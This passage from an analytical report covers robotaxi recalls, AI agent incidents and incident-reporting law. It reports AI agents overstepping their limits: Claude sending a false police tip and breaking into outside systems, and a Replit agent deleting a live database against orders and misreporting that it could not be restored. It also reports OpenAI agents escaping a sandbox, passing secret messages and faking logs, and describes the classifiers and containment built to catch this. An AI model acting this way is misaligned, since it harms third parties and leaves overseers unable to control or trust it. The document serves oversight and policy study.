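None of the school-bus violations in the recall led to a collision, so none appears in the crash statistics. Even years of such violations would barely change those statistics. Suppose that a fleet driving two million miles a week meets a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 20. That makes ten violations a week. If one in 10,000 violations ends with the car hitting a child, the fleet will hit a child about once in 19 years. At the rates in the table, it would have about 1,300 injury crashes in that time, compared with about 7,500 for human drivers over the same distance. The average crash rate hides a bad result in one situation, much as an overall accuracy score can hide a bad result for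 one group of people.

Some human drivers pass stopped school buses because they are impatient or distracted, but most don't. Waymo's cars share their software, so a single release in September 2025 gave the whole fleet the same fault within days, and any car that met a bus in the wrong circumstances could repeat it. A fine teaches the driver who receives it, but fining Waymo helps only if it leads the company to change the software, in which case a good fix reaches every car at once.

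### Freeway construction

Driverless Waymos didn't use freeways in the years IIHS studied, so that record doesn't show how they behave there. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures and how they respond to them.

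That dealt with closures planned in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with construction under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began installing new software on 16 June. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Construction zones are hard to test for because their layout can change from night to night and may contradict the map. Waymo's software had trouble recognizing them, and in some cases it also prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone. The school-bus defect was also a conflict between two sensible rules, and each new kind of road brings more pairs of rules that can conflict. Another recall, in May, concerned cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

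The remedy for construction zones also lets remote workers do more to help a car that has entered one. This is sensible if a car is stranded among machinery, but more will then depend on the workers' answers.

### Whether to pause

Twice in two months, Waymo restricted what most of its cars could do on freeways until it understood the fault, but it did not do the same for school buses in Austin. The school district had asked only for a pause during the hours when children travel, until the company could show that its cars would obey the law. Waymo presumably thought a pause unnecessary because it had already identified the cause and was installing a fix. The incidents in December, January and March suggest that this judgement was too confident.

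The argument for keeping the robotaxis running is that their passengers would still have to travel if the service stopped. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, its head Jonathan Adkins complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' safety record without complaint.

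A rough calculation can test this argument. Suppose Waymo drives 60,000 miles a week in Austin during bus hours, and human drivers would cover all of those miles during a pause. Waymo's figures for the city are 0.52 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.25 for human drivers, so a pause would cause about one extra injury crash every six weeks. The district had counted roughly one and a half violations a week. For the two risks to be equal, about one violation in nine would have to injure someone, and the true figure is surely far lower.

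On those numbers, a pause would do more harm than good. But counting injuries undervalues the pause, because most injury crashes are minor, while a car that hits a child crossing in front of a bus may kill the child. Some passengers would also have walked, taken a bus or waited an hour. Unlike the passengers, the children had no say in whether to accept the risk, and their school district had asked for the pause.

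The calculation also compares only two options. Waymo could have kept most of the service running by putting safety drivers in its Austin cars during those hours, routing the cars away from known bus stops, or barring remote workers from releasing a car while a stop arm might still be out. A ban limited to the streets around schools would have helped less, because buses pick children up all over the city, including on through roads like East Oltorf Street.

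## AI agents that acted on real systems

A Waymo car can only drive, but an agent built on a language model, such as Claude Code, can do whatever its tools allow, from filling in web forms to running commands on a server. Usually nobody checks each action before the agent takes it.

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot has a chance to notice before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. The developer can go back to an earlier model, but that won't unsend a message or restore a deleted file.

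The damage an AI agent does depends heavily on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Anthropic took 72 days to find out that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder. If an agent takes *n* actions a day, a share *p* of them are harmful, and *D* days pass before anyone notices, it will take about *npD* harmful actions. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, with one in 100,000 harmful, would take about seven harmful actions in 72 days, but would have only a 10% chance of taking one in a single day.

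### The tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running an automated test on the live web in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a tip saying it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

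Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That seems likely given the task, but a false tip would waste a detective's time either way.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found Claude's false tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The website's own safeguard stopped this tip, but it might not have stopped one that included a name and a phone number.

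Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had found no sign of a breach, but said that an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a murder was no less serious because of this.

Nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew, so faster reporting could have saved only nine or ten days. The company said it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. It could have sent a short warning sooner, since the police needed only the date and text of the tip to know to disregard it.

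### Other organisations' websites

Anthropic disclosed the tip and other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on their own web-fetching tool. Bot Mutiny's account mentions a university, a local government's property map and a state agency that charges for its data. Some of the sites belonged to federal agencies.

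Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It described the real-world impact as minimal and said that, to its knowledge, no customer data was involved. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little way to check whether the impact was minimal.

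The company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. The murder tip doesn't fit that explanation because Claude filled in a form that was open to anyone, which a model that had learned to stop at every obstacle could still have done.

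Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The same outside partner built all four tests.

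The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately allowed it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were switched off, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary use. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

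Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government, and that Google's Gemini got into three companies' sites during a security test in May.

### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic found the four break-ins in transcripts, the stored records of what its models had written and done. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed. That set contained the fourth break-in, from January.

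Anthropic said it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic published that result on 9 September, when the Philadelphia tip was more than seven weeks old and still undiscovered. The tip was much less serious than a break-in, so the result may have been correct as stated. The case also shows how much a review's findings depend on what the reviewer is looking for, since a polite message in a public form does not resemble an attack. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the October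 cases came out of a review that had begun in July.

Searching old transcripts finds harm only after it has happened. Anthropic described a classifier that works in real time in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* at the end of August. If the classifier detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly obtained internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the tip, because the model was supposed to use the web in that test.

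The company has since built more tools, which blocked all the cases in the October report when the company tested them. This is only weak evidence that they would stop a future incident, because tools designed after an incident should catch that incident.

### Disconnecting and pausing

In October Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some evaluations offline and stopped running others. It is also moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

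Evaluating agents on stored web pages widens the gap between testing and use. Customers use agents on the live web, where pages change, forms go to real people and a site may refuse a request, and stored pages leave out much of this. Simulated tools, which OpenAI used to forecast coding agents' behaviour, can close only part of the gap.

OpenAI paused more of its work than Anthropic did, but for a fixed period. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had already slowed or paused some training and releases by the start of September.

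A pause prevents further incidents while it lasts, so its value depends on what the company changes before restarting. OpenAI set out its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI also requires written safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. (Outside assessors now work inside both companies, which the next section covers.)

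Continually testing the containment is probably the most useful of these measures, because it doesn't rely on anyone's belief that a test is offline. It could have exposed the configuration error behind Anthropic's four incidents before a model used it.

OpenAI can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is fast enough to help if somebody is watching the job. In Philadelphia, however, the order would have come 72 days after the model submitted the form.

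### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

In an exchange Lemkin posted on X, the agent wrote that it had ignored the freeze and "panicked". It also told him that the data could not be restored. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. A customer who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand.

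The agent's account of its mistake is poor evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a mistake generates a plausible explanation, which may not match what produced the action. The hiring models, for example, generated opposite reasons for the same CV.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on X that an agent working in development, where programmers try out changes, had deleted data from production, the live system that customers use. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss the code without changing it. Masad also pointed out that the platform already had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

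Lemkin and Masad agree that the deletion happened. Lemkin objected that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, so he could only ask the agent to respect it. Masad stressed that the data was recoverable. Both were right, and Replit's remedies also addressed Lemkin's objection, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores its instructions.

### Limiting what an agent can do

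Better training reduces destructive behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% for that model in one set of tests, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. In a harder test, where testers had written the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

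In monitored use, fewer than 0.01% of Mythos Preview's responses circumvented a restriction. At a million responses a day, that could still mean up to 100 cases daily. Anthropic acknowledged in October that alignment training alone was not yet enough.

*Limited permissions* don't rely on the model's judgement. An agent that analyses sales figures can have an account that reads the database but can't change it. This is harder on the web. Anthropic's instructions for the Philadelphia test listed forbidden actions but left one out. A list of permitted actions would be safer, but if it excluded submitting forms, the agent couldn't use the search box on many websites.

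*Approval* means that the agent must ask a person before a step that can't be undone, such as deleting records, paying someone or contacting a stranger. People tire of answering these requests. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who has clicked "yes" fifty times is likely to read the next one less carefully, as nurses stop reading sepsis alerts. Waiting for an answer also takes time, so in July 2026 Anthropic let Claude Code carry on without one, until users objected.

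Letting a classifier approve routine actions can reduce the number of questions an agent asks. Anthropic's version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If wrongful blocks were independent, a task of 200 ordinary actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one.

*Separate test environments* let an agent work freely where mistakes don't matter. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to set folders and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, so the restriction made the agent more convenient as well as safer. The protection fails if the boundary isn't where people think it is, as happened in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests. A test database can also be smaller and more regular than the real one, so a change that works there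 may still fail in production.

*Backups* are the only one of these measures that helps after the damage is done. They restored Lemkin's data, but a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's work, and a backup offers little protection from an agent that has permission to delete it. Backups also work only for data that the owner controls. The police could delete Claude's tip from their records, but if detectives had followed it up, a backup could not have restored the time they spent on it.

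## What companies know before regulators do

Most of the evidence about how an AI system behaves in use belongs to the company that runs it. The company keeps logs of what people asked and what the system did, receives the complaints, has its internal test results, and knows about near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. For example, the Philadelphia police had Claude's false tip in their records from the day it arrived, but only Anthropic's transcripts showed that a language model had written it.

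People outside the company hold the rest of the evidence. Hospitals know which of their patients developed sepsis, and the Austin school district had cameras on its buses. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intruder in its systems and shut it out without help, KQED reports. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI came forward five days later. The agents were its own and had escaped from an isolated test environment. Until then, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI had records of its agents' behaviour but had not publicly connected them with it.

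### What the companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured how much research companies publish about AI in real use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by people at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by title and abstract and sorted them into eight categories. They split credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

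The companies' safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. When Strauss and colleagues asked two AI models to sort the testing papers further, the models classed only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantially with systems in use. Research on ethics and bias, which includes work on unequal error rates, came mostly from universities.

A keyword search for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination then matched 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%), after dividing the credit. Six company papers were about behavioural risks such as sycophancy, and neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

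The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or cheaper, so it doesn't mean 96% of their safety research ignores real use. The search terms were also narrow. The medical terms listed were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", which could miss an abstract that mentioned only patients and diagnoses.

Strauss and colleagues blame companies' neglect of deployed systems on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But universities, which don't sell chatbots, did only slightly better. Companies also devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to hallucinations and other inaccuracies (24 of 1,527, against 28 of 3,578 for universities), even though these are an obvious source of lawsuits. Universities may neglect deployed systems because they can't get the data. Companies have the data, so incentives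 probably explain part of their record.

Papers are also a poor guide to what companies do internally. OpenAI's tone team noticed that GPT-4o had become too eager to please but didn't write a paper about it. The sample leaves out system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. It also ends a month before the GPT-4o update, so it predates the postmortems and the forecasting study described in earlier sections.

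### Four reporting duties

Some laws require companies to report what goes wrong. The table compares four of them.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish |
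| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| US crash reports for driverless cars | A crash that injures someone or does more than minor damage | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others | NHTSA | Data on each crash, with some details removed |
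| US medical-device reports by manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A searchable database of reports |

The two American federal rules, NHTSA's standing order on crashes as amended in June 2025 and Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, are the most established and make the most information public.

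Under all four rules, the deadline starts when the company finds out. Anthropic's warning about the Philadelphia tip would have met a 15-day deadline, because the 72 days before it discovered the tip would not have counted. A company that monitors its system badly can therefore obey a reporting law and still tell people far too late.

### The postponed European rule

It is doubtful that anyone has to file an incident report under the EU's AI Act yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the article on incident reports was not postponed, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable. But that article covers only "high-risk" systems, as the European Commission's *Article 73* sets out, and the provisions that define these systems don't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products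 such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these provisions, gives late technical standards and late national arrangements as the reasons.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the requirements will cover systems already on the market in December 2027 only if the supplier substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. The effect of this rule will depend largely on what counts as substantial. A supplier of hiring software might argue that replacing the language model while keeping the same interface is a routine update, although the experiments on CVs showed that such a change can alter who gets an interview.

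The delay did not affect a separate duty for the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, according to the National Law Review. Their makers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They also agree to monitor the press and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems.

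### California's threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It lists four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm: theft of or tampering with the model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

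In the other kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack was the law's first prominent test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of OpenAI's role because OpenAI disclosed it.

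Arnold and Llerena had already argued that the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define these incidents identically, might not cover the attack. They say officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether risk has risen, without the details a report is supposed to supply. Even a compulsory report has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

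OpenAI did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it, but on 21 August it asked California to widen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wants the law to apply to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. These changes would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the Philadelphia tip, because the form was open to anyone, or a chatbot that flatters people in distress.

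A large developer, which has annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. The maximum penalty for a violation is therefore less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### Failures without an incident

A gradual decline happens on no particular date. If a device screens 10,000 people a year, 300 of whom are ill, and its sensitivity slips from 90% to 80%, it misses 60 of the ill people instead of 30. Any one of the extra 30 may be badly harmed, but the doctor treating that patient sees a kind of error the device has always made. The FDA's rule would require a report if the manufacturer had reason to suspect that the device had contributed to the harm. Nobody will suspect a decline, though, until someone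 counts the misses. The faults in Claude Code injured nobody, so none of the four rules would have applied even if the product had been within their scope.

Unequal error rates are hard to report for a similar reason. The EU's rule comes closest to covering them, because it counts a breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. But a supplier that never compares its results by group may never learn of a breach, and then has nothing to report. New York City's audit law requires employers to commission that comparison, but only for hiring and promotion tools. California's law leaves discrimination out of its definition of catastrophic risk, as critics told CalMatters (2025).

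The FDA's rule requires companies to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat could cause serious injury. NHTSA's crash order has no such requirement for near misses. Waymo did not have to report under the order when its cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so NHTSA had to request those reports in the inquiry that led to its recall query.

Periodic reports would suit these failures better than incident reports. Every three months, a company could report its error rates for each group and how often people used the system, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for unreleased models, partly because companies would have less reason to rush an assessment before a launch. They also warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies benefit from assessing less thoroughly. California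 already requires large developers to send a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of their internal use of models, but only for catastrophic risks.

### Postmortems and incident databases

The most detailed public accounts of failures have come from companies that had no legal duty to write them. OpenAI's postmortem on GPT-4o and Anthropic's two on Claude explained training signals, server faults and caching in more depth than any of the four rules requires. But all three followed public complaints, so they reveal little about how many faults companies find and fix without disclosing them. Anthropic's October 2026 report is better evidence of candour, because the police did not notice the false tip until the company told them.

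Incident databases collect failures from many organisations. The AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports that people submit, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news articles automatically. Both therefore over-represent events that are newsworthy or were filmed. If there are 100 robotaxi incidents and half reach the press, a database will list 50. If hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 people and one case in a thousand reaches the press, it will list ten. A reader comparing the counts would conclude that robotaxis were the bigger problem.

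The counts also don't include how much the systems were used, the same weakness that Lin and colleagues identified in compliance data. A database is most useful for showing developers that a kind of failure has happened at least once, so they can test for it.

A company's disclosure can also help its competitors find problems in their own systems. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. Their engineers presumably knew what to search for because they had learned what happened elsewhere. Leading developers also exchange information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though mostly out of public view. Competitors don't always act on what they learn, as Amazon and Kairos showed after the first *Gender Shades* audit.

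### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff from METR would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

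The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can notice a redaction more easily than a question that nobody was allowed to investigate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate. Their valuable August report described how the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded.

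Anthropic compares its METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR is in a stronger position to publish its findings, since bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required annual outside audits. Under SB 53, large developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

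### Speed, liability and choice

Companies can argue that they learn about faults first and repair them fastest. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, long before a 15-day report would have been due. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), accepts that companies hold much of the expertise. It would let them design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, and it wants California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. (Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and another to the office that receives the incident reports.)

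The need to act quickly is a good reason to let a company repair a system without asking permission, but a weak reason to exempt it from reporting afterwards. Under the EU's rule, however, a supplier investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This should rarely delay a software repair, since engineers can keep a copy of the faulty version.

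Fear of liability is a more serious obstacle. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed logs can show bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so it is rational for a company to keep them private. The lawsuits against OpenAI allege that it ignored internal warnings about GPT-4o. An executive who reads those complaints might conclude it is safer if nobody writes such warnings down.

Critics reply that companies choose what to measure as well as what to disclose. None of OpenAI's tests required for release measured sycophancy, and Workday's lawyers kept its bias tests out of court. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI says it is still unclear what OpenAI knew about its agents and when. Public bodies can be just as slow to disclose problems, so commercial pressure can't be the only cause of delay. British police chiefs had the findings on biased face recognition for more than a year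 before the data protection regulator heard of them.

The critics have the stronger argument here, because a company can publish a good postmortem about one fault and still miss others that it did not look for.

### Safe harbours

Strauss and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it discloses a problem. They base it on the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file when they see signs of illegal transactions. The law protects banks from lawsuits over reports made in good faith and forbids them to reveal that a report exists.

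If the proposal protects only the act of reporting, company lawyers will still worry that a plaintiff could demand the underlying tests. If it also protects the tests, people who were harmed may lose their best evidence. Job applicants suing Workday have already failed to obtain its bias tests, so a protected report to a regulator would leave them no worse off and the regulator better informed. In lawsuits where a court would have ordered disclosure, the same protection would seriously hurt the plaintiffs.

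Banks keep their reports secret to avoid warning suspected criminals, but such secrecy suits AI products badly because hospitals and programmers need to know when a product is faulty. Medical device reporting is a better precedent. The FDA publishes manufacturers' reports, and under its rules, filing one is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. According to act legal, the European Commission likewise says that reporting a serious incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. Such statements protect companies less than immunity from lawsuits would, but they leave the facts available to everyone.

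Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This should work for device makers, because there are thousands of them. But so few companies train the largest models that readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described, unless the state made the report too vague to be useful.

### Giving researchers access

Strauss and colleagues also want companies to give outsiders tiered access to their logs. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Researchers would get legal protection too, because they can be sued for testing a product without permission.

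Limited samples would reveal common faults but not rare ones. By the rule from the section on forecasting, a harm that never appears in 10,000 conversations could still occur at a rate of 0.03%, or 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

Privacy protection makes small groups even harder to study. The proposal relies on *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the data to make it hard to tell whether a particular person is included. In a common version, if each person can change a count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14.

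Noise of that size would hide the seven or so people in a sample of 10,000 ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a million users there would be about 700, and an error of 14 would hardly matter. Researchers would therefore learn more if the company ran their questions on its full logs and released only the noisy totals. An outside auditor would have to check that the company had run them properly.

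Logs also record only what happens inside the product. In the Oxford trial, many people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer, and the chat logs would not have shown this. Logs also don't record whether a patient went to hospital or a rejected applicant was qualified. To find out, researchers would have to link a company's logs to medical or employment records, which would make it easier to identify the people in them.
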